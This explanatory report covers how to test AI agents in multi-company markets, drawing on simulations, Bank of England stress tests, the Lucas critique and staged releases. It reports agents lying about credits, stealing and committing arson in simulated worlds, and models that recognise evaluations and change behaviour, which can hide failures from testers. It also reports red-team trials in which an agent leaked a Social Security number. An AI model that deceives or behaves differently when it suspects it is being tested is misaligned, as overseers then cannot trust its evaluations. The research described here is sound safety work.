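In a multi-vendor ecosystem, such as a shared market, the agents come from several companies, none of which controls the whole. Each company knows its own agent's instructions, tools and spending limits, and decides when to update it. It knows little or none of this about the agents of its competitors, suppliers and customers, and it cannot know in advance how many of each its agent will meet.

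Ordinary risk analysis stops short of this case. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia, assumes that one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. It describes six ways in which a group of agents can fail:

- errors spread from agent to agent;
- messages get lost or misread;
- agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs;
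- agents agree with one another instead of checking one another;
- agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or want;
- goals that make sense for each agent produce a bad result for the group.

All six can also happen between companies, but then the tester lacks the information to look for them. For example, an organisation can list which model each of its own agents runs on, but in a market it would have to ask its rivals about theirs. The guide defers open markets and separately governed agents to future work.

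In the sell-off example, a company cannot learn whether the market is safe by testing only its own agents. Suppose it runs 100 of the 1,000 trading agents, with thresholds spread over 0 to 20%, and competitors run the other 900. If the competitors' thresholds also go up to 20%, the feedback factor is 0.5. If they only go up to 8%, it is about 1.2, and a small shock can bring down the market. The tipping point is reached when the competitors' thresholds go up to about 9.5%. Switching off all the company's own agents would only move that point to 9%.

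### Five worlds with ten agents each

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents behave differently when their neighbours run on other companies' models. It simulates a town with more than 40 places and ten agents, each with a role such as scientist or conflict mediator. The agents have memories and more than 120 tools. They constantly lose energy, need credits to recharge, and die if their energy runs out. They can propose new rules, which pass with 70% support. The town's rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the simulation includes tools for all three.

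Emergence AI ran five such worlds for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions. In four of them, a single model controlled all ten agents. In the mixed world, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast controlled three agents each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini controlled two each. The crime counts below come from the company's own account, *Emergence World*.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
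| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Akkil and colleagues then compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in the two settings.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, alone | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
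| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

They call this change normative drift and conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it. Emergence AI's page makes the stronger claim that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Its evidence is three actions by one Claude agent, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none.

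This looks more like retaliation than a new norm, since Kade's only target was the agent that had attacked it. Nobody burned down homes in the all-Claude world, so the agents there may have had the same tendency to retaliate but nothing to trigger it. Adding one scripted arsonist to that world would test this. Either way, testing Claude agents only with each other missed something that happened when they were mixed with other agents.

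The largest change was in Grok's agents, which broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed world as in the all-Grok world. Agents in the all-Grok world had answered punches with punches from the first day, and calmer neighbours may have interrupted this retaliation. But the mixed world's three Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their neighbours from that of their roles. Some roles encourage conflict, such as the conflict mediator, whose instructions recommend physical confrontations.

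Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI's page links this to the deaths of seven agents, which is a simpler explanation. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations in the paper's breakdown, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

The all-Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the program's ledger showed that it had some. A tester who counted only crimes would have missed these lies. The ledger was also needed to check the language model that searched for lies, because the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 it flagged in the mixed world.

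### What one reported run can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each world "several times", without saying how many. They write that the overall pattern was the same every time, but they give figures for only one run of each world, which they consider representative.

The reported runs show that ten Grok agents can wipe themselves out in four days and that a Claude agent can steal when provoked, but they are weak evidence of how often such things happen. The reported all-Claude run contained no crime, yet from that run alone a tester could not rule out that 95% of such runs would contain one. Three runs without a crime would lower that figure to 63%.

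The published counts are also inconsistent. The company's page gives 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Only the large differences between worlds, such as 683 crimes versus none, deserve much weight.

Emergence has a commercial interest in the subject because, according to Verdict, it builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system obeys stated rules. None of the five worlds tested such a layer. The paper is more careful than the publicity and makes no causal claims about the models. The company has released the prompts and logs for others to check.

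The mixed world is also only one of many possible mixes. Four models can fill ten roles in just over a million ways. Even if only the number of agents on each model matters, there are 286 combinations, and the study covers five. A tester who does not know which mix will arise could run a sensitivity analysis that varies each model's share to find the shares at which the outcome changes.

### Standing in for another company's agent

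The easiest way to simulate another company's agent is to give a public model a guessed prompt. Emergence World used public models with invented roles for all its agents, as did Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market of buyer and seller agents. Ye and colleagues found that even a prompt's layout can change how an agent behaves, so an agent with a guessed prompt may behave very differently from the real one. A competitor may also use a private model that the tester cannot run. Guessed prompts are therefore better for showing that a failure is possible than for estimating how likely it is, and a tester should try a wide range of them.

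A tester who calls the other company's real agent doesn't have to guess its prompt, tools and limits. But the owner has to agree, and learns something about the tester's agent. Unless the owner provides a test account, a simulated order could become a real one. The tester also cannot save the agent's state and continue from it several times, which rare-event methods such as splitting require. The owner may also update the agent during the test.

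A tester can instead infer a profile from logs of past dealings, for instance by fitting a formula to the other agent's decisions. The tester needs no permission to use its own logs, but the profile is reliable only for conditions that have already occurred. In the sell-off with 900 outside agents, suppose the price has never fallen by more than 3%, and 45 of those agents sold for each percentage point it fell. If the tester assumes that this rate continues up to 20%, it will predict that a 2% shock ends in a 4% fall. But the logs would be the same if the other 765 agents all had thresholds between 3% and 8%, and the shock would then end in a fall of about 11.6%.

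### When companies answer for themselves

Companies know how their own agents or staff would react, and the Bank of England has shown how to collect that knowledge. In June 2023 it launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario, a rehearsal of a market crisis. It involved firms directly because models, which central banks had mostly used to study the whole system, struggle to capture complex behaviour under stress (Bank of England, 2024). Traditional stress tests do involve firms, but they usually cover a single sector and leave out its interactions with others.

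About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. They accounted for more than 60% of trading in gilts (British government bonds). The scenario was a geopolitical shock lasting ten business days. It included the default of a hedge fund and daily figures for about 40 market variables.

In the first round, firms other than banks worked out how the shock would affect them each day and how they would respond. Banks described how they would trade and whom they would lend to. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms that had not taken part, checked them against its own model and looked for contradictions between firms. It then discussed the results with the participants and used their combined answers to make the scenario more severe, with larger falls in corporate bond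 prices and tighter lending. In the second round, the firms considered how they would change their responses.

Some expectations were wrong. More than half of the fund managers counted on borrowing more through repo, which is short-term borrowing against securities, to meet urgent needs for cash. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had enough money to lend but worried that borrowers would not repay. Firms also misjudged the deposits that clearing houses would demand as protection against default. The median estimate by the clearing houses' members was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. Overestimating is the safer error, but the Bank warns that the same method could produce estimates that are too low in a different crisis.

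In the market for sterling corporate bonds, about £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer in the first round. Prices fell further in the second round, and about £2 billion of orders still had no buyer. Each firm had sensible reasons to sell, but together they tried to sell more than the few willing banks would buy, which a stress test of a single firm would not have revealed.

The organiser can also tell from two rounds whether a cascade would keep growing. In the sell-off with 1,000 agents and thresholds up to 8%, the owners would report 125 sales in response to a 1% fall, which would take the fall to 2.25%. Asked about a 2.25% fall, they would report 281 sales in total, or 156 more. The feedback factor is 156 divided by 125, or 1.25, so the organiser can tell without running more rounds that the market would collapse. This works only if the agents' thresholds are spread evenly. In the Bank's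 exercise, further falls in corporate bond prices did not lead to significant extra sales, so the Bank found no such spiral in that market.

The method relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour. The Bank notes that in a real crisis, decision makers at banks might be more cautious about buying than they said they would be. Its figures also depend on what firms owned on 31 October 2023, more than a year before the report appeared.

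The Bank planned to update the findings between exercises by building its own models of the whole system. The Risk.net article *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* reports that the Bank was setting up a permanent team of about six to ten people, who would begin with agent-based models. Firms' answers can supply the rules for such a model, which can then run far more scenarios than firms have time to answer.

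### Who could organise this for AI agents

The Bank's method might work better for AI agents than for people, because a company does not have to predict what its agent would do. The company could run the agent on its own servers, feed it the shared scenario and return only the resulting orders or messages. Its prompts would stay private, and the exchange could go on for hundreds of rounds. But a company could enter a better-behaved version than the one it sells, so the organiser would need to compare the agent's behaviour in the test with records from the real market.

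A regulator is the most natural organiser, since firms already trust it with confidential information. In its second exercise, on private markets, the Bank will publish findings about the whole system but not about individual firms, according to a document from AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and other investment managers. The central banks behind Project Logos will run their own simulated portfolio managers, and the project's description does not mention collecting firms' agents. Many other markets, such as online retail, have no regulator with a comparable view of the participants.

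A marketplace could organise a test on its own code, but sellers might not want to reveal how their agents bargain to a company that profits from their sales. A model provider could simulate the agents that run on its models if its customers agreed, but it would know little about agents that run on a competitor's models.

Hiding an agent's prompt is not enough to keep a company's information confidential, because anyone who can query the agent many times can work out its limits, such as the lowest price it will accept. The organiser should therefore pass messages between agents, keep the full record to itself and limit how many times one company's agent can query another's.

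Competitors who share their future prices or pricing rules may also break competition law, even if their purpose is safety. An independent organiser that returns only combined results reduces this risk, but pricing agents could still learn from those results that undercutting rivals is unprofitable. The sellers that Huang and colleagues simulated sometimes colluded even without such information. Telling companies that the market failed, and which of their own agent's actions contributed, would be safer than telling them how their rivals set prices.

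People's time would probably cost more than computation. Suppose 50 companies each enter 20 agents, and each agent makes 100 decisions per run. At the average price per call in Qian's economy, a run costs about $320 and 300 runs cost just under $100,000. The Bank of England's first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. The Bank began the second in December 2025 and sent firms the scenario in June 2026, according to its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), and the final report is due in early 2027. Companies could shorten this process by agreeing on a standard test connection in advance, so that they don't have to negotiate access for each new exercise.

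Some agents would still be missing, especially those of small companies and private individuals. The Bank's sample also leaned towards large firms, so it estimated the rest from other data and from talking to the industry. The organiser of an AI agent test would have to fill the gap with public models and guessed prompts, and should repeat the test with different guesses to see whether the result depends on them.

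## When the agents and people change after the test

Even a test that includes every company's real agents describes the market only as it was on that day. The data that validate a simulation also come from a particular date. Four things can make a sound result misleading:

- companies update the models, prompts or tools behind their agents;
- people and firms change their behaviour because the agents are there;
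- participants react to the safeguards that the test recommended;
- agents act differently during the test because they suspect that it is one.

### An update that improves every agent

In the sell-off example, suppose an update narrows the range of the agents' selling thresholds from 0–20% to 0–8%, so each new threshold is still within the old range. If a tester runs the agents one by one through a recorded 20% crash, the update looks like an improvement because the average agent now sells after a 4% loss instead of 10%. But the update also raises the feedback factor from 0.5 to 1.25, so a 1% shock now ends in an 11% crash instead of a 2% dip.

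The danger can also build up gradually. If a share q of the agents has the update, the factor is 0.5 + 0.75q. A 1% drop grows to 4% when a third of the agents have the update and to 8% when half do. The factor reaches 1 when two-thirds have it, and the company whose release brings it to that point may have changed only a few agents.

### People who respond to new rules

Economists faced a similar problem when they used statistical models to compare government policies. Such a model has the form

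yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, e is a random shock and θ is a list of numbers describing how people behave, estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed x and left θ alone. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. He replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that policy follows. When the rule changes, the behaviour changes too, and this objection became known as the Lucas critique.

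One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. He used an interest rate of 14% and machines that lose 15% of their value each year. Ignoring profit tax, a $100 machine costs $29 to hold for a year. A permanent 10% credit cuts that cost by only $2.90, because the machine is cheaper to buy but also worth less a year later, when new machines still get the credit. If the credit instead lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average, holding the machine costs $17.60 when the credit is on and $30.70 when it is off. That $13.10 difference makes the incentive to buy about 4.5 times as strong as a model that treats every credit as permanent would predict. Lucas noted that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

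He also argued that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate a new policy. Similarly, a simulated market could track last month's prices closely and still be wrong about a market full of new agents. For example, sales records from before the release of shopping agents would not show businesses rushing to make the first offer.

Lucas thought people's responses could be predicted if they knew and understood the new rule. He advised policy makers to take citizens "into their confidence". A marketplace could similarly announce its rules for agents and ask sellers how they would respond before simulating the result.

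### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem under the name performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, consider a model with parameters θ whose use changes the data it will face. They call the resulting data D(θ), and measure the model by its performative risk,

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

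Perdomo and colleagues introduce the problem with a bank that charges risky borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of borrowers default before the bank uses any predictions, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to actual defaults. A model trained on the old records predicts 5%. The bank raises its rates, and 7.5% default. The retrained model predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 10%, where they are accurate, but half of those defaults result from the bank's own predictions. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

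Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a squared error the condition is ε < 1. In the bank example ε is 0.5, so the predictions settle. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of defaults, the predictions would keep climbing. In another of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, as when a road clears whenever an app forecasts a jam. The retrained model then keeps flipping between 0 and 1.

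A company that tests its agents, adjusts them, releases them and tests again is following much the same procedure. If its results stop changing, it may have reached a stable point, but that point is not necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that find stable points settle on the model with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a wide class of learning algorithms converges to stability, but it does not show that the result is good.

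The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data. In a multi-vendor ecosystem, competitors may update their agents between releases, so conditions can keep changing from one test to the next even when people react only mildly.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a measure of how far a platform can steer its participants, called performative power. In the sell-off, the effect of an update also depends on the company's size. If a company with 1% of the agents narrows their thresholds to 0 to 8%, the feedback factor rises only from 0.5 to 0.5075, but the same change by a company with 70% of the agents raises it past 1. Small companies can reasonably treat the market as given when they test their own update, unless many others are making the same change.

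### A trading halt that traders can see coming

Suppose the testers recommend that the exchange halt trading whenever the price is down 5%. With thresholds spread over 0 to 20%, a 1% shock grows into a 2% fall, so the halt looks like a harmless precaution. But 750 of the 1,000 agents have thresholds above 5% and can no longer count on selling, which gives their owners a reason to lower the thresholds. If a third of these agents move to thresholds spread over 0 to 5%, the feedback factor reaches 1, and if all of them do, it reaches 2. In either case, the halt still limits large crashes, but a 1% shock now pushes the price down 5% instead of 2%.

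A simulation whose traders never change their thresholds would miss this. The owners' reaction also depends on how long a halt lasts and whether they expect prices to recover, so the same halt could harm one market but not another.

### Agents that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers look for it in the model's written reasoning, its answers to direct questions, and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works).

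In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied an experimental training run of OpenAI's o3 model. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests the figure stayed at zero. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), also tracked all reasoning about grading or oversight. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples late in the run to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had better motives or had stopped writing down its suspicions.

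Researchers can ask a model directly whether a record comes from a test, instead of relying on whether it mentions this unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. In each closed model family, the newest model tested scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness of being tested, assuming the model answers honestly. Ratings of real-use records also depended on which model had produced them, and every judge considered those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

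Internal activations can reveal suspicions that a model does not write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these shares of turns in its behavioural tests:

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
| --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Written only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Excluding unclear cases, someone who read only the model's text would have found about one in seven of the turns with signs of test awareness. The internal measure suggested that the model considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

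Later models still have this problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report published with the model, describes its written awareness of being tested as significantly higher than in earlier models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's awareness as significant and not always written down. An update can raise awareness without any change in the training data. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often an open model wrote that it was being tested.

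It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports that adding remarks about being tested to the reasoning of eight open models, or removing them, shifted the models' answers only slightly. Anthropic instead suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. This modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, including cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The first study changed only the written reasoning, so suspicions that a model doesn't write down could still affect its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

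### What suspicion does to a simulated world

A simulated market gives agents many chances to notice something odd. If each of ten agents independently became suspicious in 29% of runs, 97% of runs would contain at least one suspicious agent, which could message its suspicion to others. The 29% figure comes from tests that try to provoke misconduct, so an ordinary market simulation may arouse less suspicion.

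A test can miss a systemic failure if the agents suspect they are being tested. In the market with thresholds of 0 to 8% and a feedback factor of 1.25, suppose 40% of the agents hold on to their assets during the test because they think a cautious agent will score better. The factor drops to 0.75 and a 1% shock grows to only a 4% fall, so the test would miss the 11% crash. A test can also overstate the risk, since a model may misbehave when it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences, as Li and colleagues point out.

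Adding detail to a simulation may not do much to stop agents from recognising it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in a set of open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A simulated supplier with a full company history but no sensible reason to negotiate could therefore still look like a test. Testers can also run the same market with and without obvious signs that it is artificial and compare how often the agents sell. If the results differ, the agents are responding to the test itself, but matching results could mean that they recognised both versions.

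### Letting the simulated participants adapt

One remedy for the Lucas critique is to let participants learn inside the simulation. Byrd and colleagues built ABIDES partly to answer the economist Daniel Friedman's old objection that modellers have to choose simulated traders' strategies from outside. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (Karpe, Fang and colleagues, 2020) used ABIDES to train a program that executes large orders. Every 30 seconds, the program chose how much to trade and where to place its orders. In some scenarios it learned to spread the order evenly over the day, a standard strategy. But the rest of the market consisted of replayed orders from 2003 and traders with fixed rules, so no other trader learned to exploit the program.

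Letting everyone learn is more realistic, but it requires another assumption about how they learn. In the simulated fund, only the Q-learning investors left while the economy was strong, so a simulation with the wrong learning method can wrongly predict how people and agents will adapt.

Economists have had a similar difficulty. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early method that let people's expectations respond to policy within existing models. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman discusses how the Lucas critique can also apply to such remedies, and he proposes modelling policy as a choice too. For an agent market, this would mean simulating an operator who changes the safeguards when traders get around them.

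Another approach is empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which the tester simulates different mixes of a few strategies and records each strategy's average payoff in each mix. The tester then looks for an equilibrium, a mix in which no participant would gain by being the only one to switch strategies. Byrd and colleagues mention a study that used this method to analyse spoofing, the placing of deceptive orders.

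Suppose many small firms in the sell-off each choose between wide thresholds (0 to 20%) and narrow ones (0 to 8%). After a 1% shock, agents sell exactly at their thresholds, the price does not recover, and unsold shares are worth the final price. The table gives the average loss for one small firm's clients.

| What the other firms choose | Final fall in price | Loss with wide thresholds | Loss with narrow thresholds |
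| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All wide | 2% | 1.90% | 1.75% |
| Half wide, half narrow | 8% | 6.40% | 4.00% |
| All narrow | 11% | 7.98% | 4.00% |

Narrow thresholds are better for each firm whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is one where every firm chooses them. Clients then lose 4%, more than twice what they would lose if all firms kept wide thresholds. A tester who simulated only the wide thresholds firms use today would have called the market safe.

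The result depends on who sets the thresholds. If two firms ran 500 agents each, a firm that switched to narrow thresholds while the other kept wide ones would raise its own clients' loss from 1.90% to 4%, because its sales would deepen the fall. Both firms keeping wide thresholds would therefore also be an equilibrium. The result also depends on the recovery assumption, since a firm that sold early would regret it if the price bounced back.

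The analysis covers only the strategies on the tester's list, and the number of mixes grows quickly as strategies are added. With ten firms, two strategies give 11 mixes and five give 1,001. A joint test of 1,000 agents costs an estimated $320 per run, so running 11 mixes 300 times each would cost just over $1 million.

### Testing a range and deciding when to test again

When nobody can predict how participants will adapt, a tester can look for the point at which adaptation becomes dangerous. In the sell-off, the feedback factor stays below 1 as long as the thresholds are spread evenly up to a maximum above 10%. A result that states this condition stays useful longer than one that only calls the system stable, because an operator can check whether the condition still holds. The tester should also vary together the reactions to the safeguards and the share of agents that hold back under suspicion.

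Rules for retesting could follow from those limits. ESMA's guidance on retesting covers only changes to a firm's own algorithm. A sensible rule for a shared market would cover changes elsewhere too, and require a new joint test when:

- one model or provider comes to run a larger share of the agents than the test covered;
- the operator introduces or changes a safeguard;
- a measured quantity, such as the feedback factor, leaves the tested range;
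- a fixed period has passed, even if nobody has reported a change.

Requiring a full test after every update would be impractical. If 50 companies each updated their agents once a month, the 600 joint tests a year would cost about $60 million in computing alone, at nearly $100,000 each. A cheaper check is to put each updated agent through a fixed set of price falls and record where it sells. An operator who collected those thresholds could see the range shrink from 20% to 8% without repeating the joint test, even though every agent passed its own test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of any such behavioural test, so the operator would still need to compare the results with real trades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish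 reliability across settings.

### Which findings survive adaptation

The best argument for trusting qualitative findings is that adaptation changes the numbers in a mechanism but often leaves the mechanism intact. Forced sales lower prices however firms choose their thresholds, and closely spaced thresholds make a cascade more likely. The Nasdaq simulation is some evidence for this, because its prediction about traders jumping ahead of others' orders held up even though dealers had since changed their strategies. Perdomo and colleagues provide some theoretical support by proving that, under certain conditions on the loss, all stable points lie close to the best possible model when the data depend only weakly on the model.

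The Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment, is strong evidence on the other side. Models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In Lucas's account, producers who see their own price rise can't tell whether demand for their product or the general price level has gone up, so they produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected. The trade-off looks stable as long as expected inflation stays constant. If the government raises inflation permanently, expectations catch up and the extra output disappears, so adaptation removes the effect instead of only changing its size. Keynesian economists disputed how much this explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, but the logic doesn't depend on that episode.

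The trading halt fails for a similar reason. It looked harmless because of how traders behaved in the simulation, but it gives them a motive to behave differently. Findings about what can go wrong are therefore likely to stay true for longer than findings that a safeguard works. Before recommending a safeguard, testers should let participants try to get around it in the simulation, and after release they should retest it before other findings.

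## Simulation compared with staged release and live trials

A simulation describes agents and people as they were on one date, so companies also test new agents in real use. In a staged release, a company gives the agent to a small share of users or traffic first and widens its use if nothing goes wrong. A live trial is an experiment of fixed length with real people or systems. Both methods test the agent with real customers and competitors instead of simulated ones, but they can also expose people to the failures the company is looking for.

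The usual form of staged release is the canary release. A company might send 1% of its traffic to the new version, compare errors and complaints with those of the old version, and then raise the share to 5%, 20% and finally 100%.

Paper trading avoids the risk of a live trial. The agent reads live prices, but a program records its orders instead of sending them to the market, and calculates what they would have earned. A language model cannot have seen the outcomes in its training data, as it may have with old prices. But other traders do not react to the agent's orders, which is also a weakness of replaying recorded prices.

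### The sell-off at each level of adoption

A canary comparison assumes that the new version affects only the people who use it. When users affect one another, which statisticians call interference, the comparison can be badly wrong.

Suppose that in the market of 1,000 traders, a share a of them hand their selling to new agents with thresholds spread over 0 to 8%. The other traders hold their shares whatever happens. The feedback factor is 1.25 at full adoption and 1.25a before that, so a small shock ends up

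1 / (1 − 1.25a)

times as large. The table follows a 1% shock. As before, agents sell exactly at their thresholds and the price does not recover.

| Share of traders using the agent | Feedback factor | Final fall in price | Average loss, agents' clients | Average loss, other traders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01% | 0.95% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.14% | 1.06% | 1.14% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 2.67% | 2.22% | 2.67% |
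| 70% | 0.88 | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 9% | 4% | 9% |

From 70% adoption, a 1% shock makes every agent sell. From 80%, any shock does, however small.

In every row, the agents' clients lose less than the other traders, because some of the clients sell before the price has finished falling. A canary that compares the two groups therefore passes at every stage by a growing margin. But without the agents, everyone would have lost 1%. At 50% adoption, the agents' clients lose more than twice that, and the other traders lose even more.

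A fixed limit doesn't help much. Suppose the operator stops the release if a 1% shock leads to a fall of more than 3%. The release passes at 1%, 10% and 50%, but at the next stage, 70%, the shock leads to an 8% crash.

The operator can predict the crash by measuring how much the market amplifies shocks at each stage. The inverse of the amplification falls in a straight line as adoption grows, from 0.99 at 1% adoption to 0.875 at 10% and 0.375 at 50%. Extended further, the line reaches zero at 80%.

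However, early measurements give imprecise estimates of the tipping point. If the operator can measure amplification only to within 5%, a measurement at 10% adoption puts the tipping point anywhere from 59% to 123%, so the operator can't tell whether full adoption is safe. At 50% adoption, the same error gives a range of 78% to 82%. The line also stays straight only if later users' agents have the same thresholds as the first users' agents, and the first users are often volunteers.

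The trial also has to include some shocks. If each trading hour has a 1 in 100 chance of a 1% shock, a two-week trial of 65 trading hours has a 52% chance of containing none. Testers can use smaller shocks, which are more frequent, but these are harder to distinguish from ordinary price movements. In a simulation, testers can add as many shocks as they need.

### Releasing to whole groups

A cluster-randomised rollout reduces interference by randomly choosing whole groups, such as cities or separate marketplaces, and giving the agent to everyone in them. If traders were split equally among 20 separate markets, full adoption in one market would reveal the 11% crash while exposing 5% of traders. In a single combined market, 70% of all traders would have to use the agent before a 1% shock made every agent sell.

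This works only if the groups rarely affect one another. Traders who own shares in several markets may sell in one to cover losses in another, which would spread the crash and make the untreated markets look worse. Twenty markets also provide only 20 observations, however many traders they contain, just as a simulated market provides one per run.

A company usually cannot run such a rollout in a shared market, because its competitors decide who gets their agents. A regulator or marketplace owner can come closer, as American regulators did in their 2016 trial of wider price steps.

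### Knight Capital's eighth server

A staged release can itself cause a failure, because old and new versions run side by side in a combination that nobody has tested. Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened.

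From 27 July, Knight installed new code on its order-routing system a few servers at a time, to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed shares and had not retested the old function, so the function no longer stopped when it had filled an order.

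On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market for 212 customer requests that were already complete, which led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, a normal response to a bad release. But incoming orders still carried the signal, so those orders activated the old function on the seven servers too.

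Knight's staged rollout gave no warning because the orders the new code was written to handle didn't arrive until the programme began. Only one of the eight servers was faulty, but the damage was still large because nothing limited how many orders that server could send. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so the error also affected traders unconnected to Knight.

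A company releasing a trading agent to 1% of its clients should therefore also cap the total value of the agent's orders. It should test the old and new versions running together, and test rolling back to the old version. Someone also has to act on the warnings. Before the market opened, an internal Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them.

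### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

Live trials with language-model agents have so far been small. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and long-term memory, along with access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

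The paper documents eleven cases. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, then passed on the whole email, including the number. Another agreed to protect an outsider's secret and, with the outsider's approval, wiped its own email set-up, but the email with the secret was still on the provider's server. Two agents instructed to respond to each other's messages did so for at least nine days.

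Most simulations would stop too early to catch the two agents' nine-day conversation. The million-agent run of OASIS, for example, covered three simulated hours. A spending alarm might also have missed the conversation, since the agents used only about 60,000 tokens.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. The researchers were trying to provoke problems, and the agents' software was at an early stage, with scheduled tasks that often failed to run. Live trials can also be hard to interpret. The experiment with the two agents followed a false alarm, in which an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation. A person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

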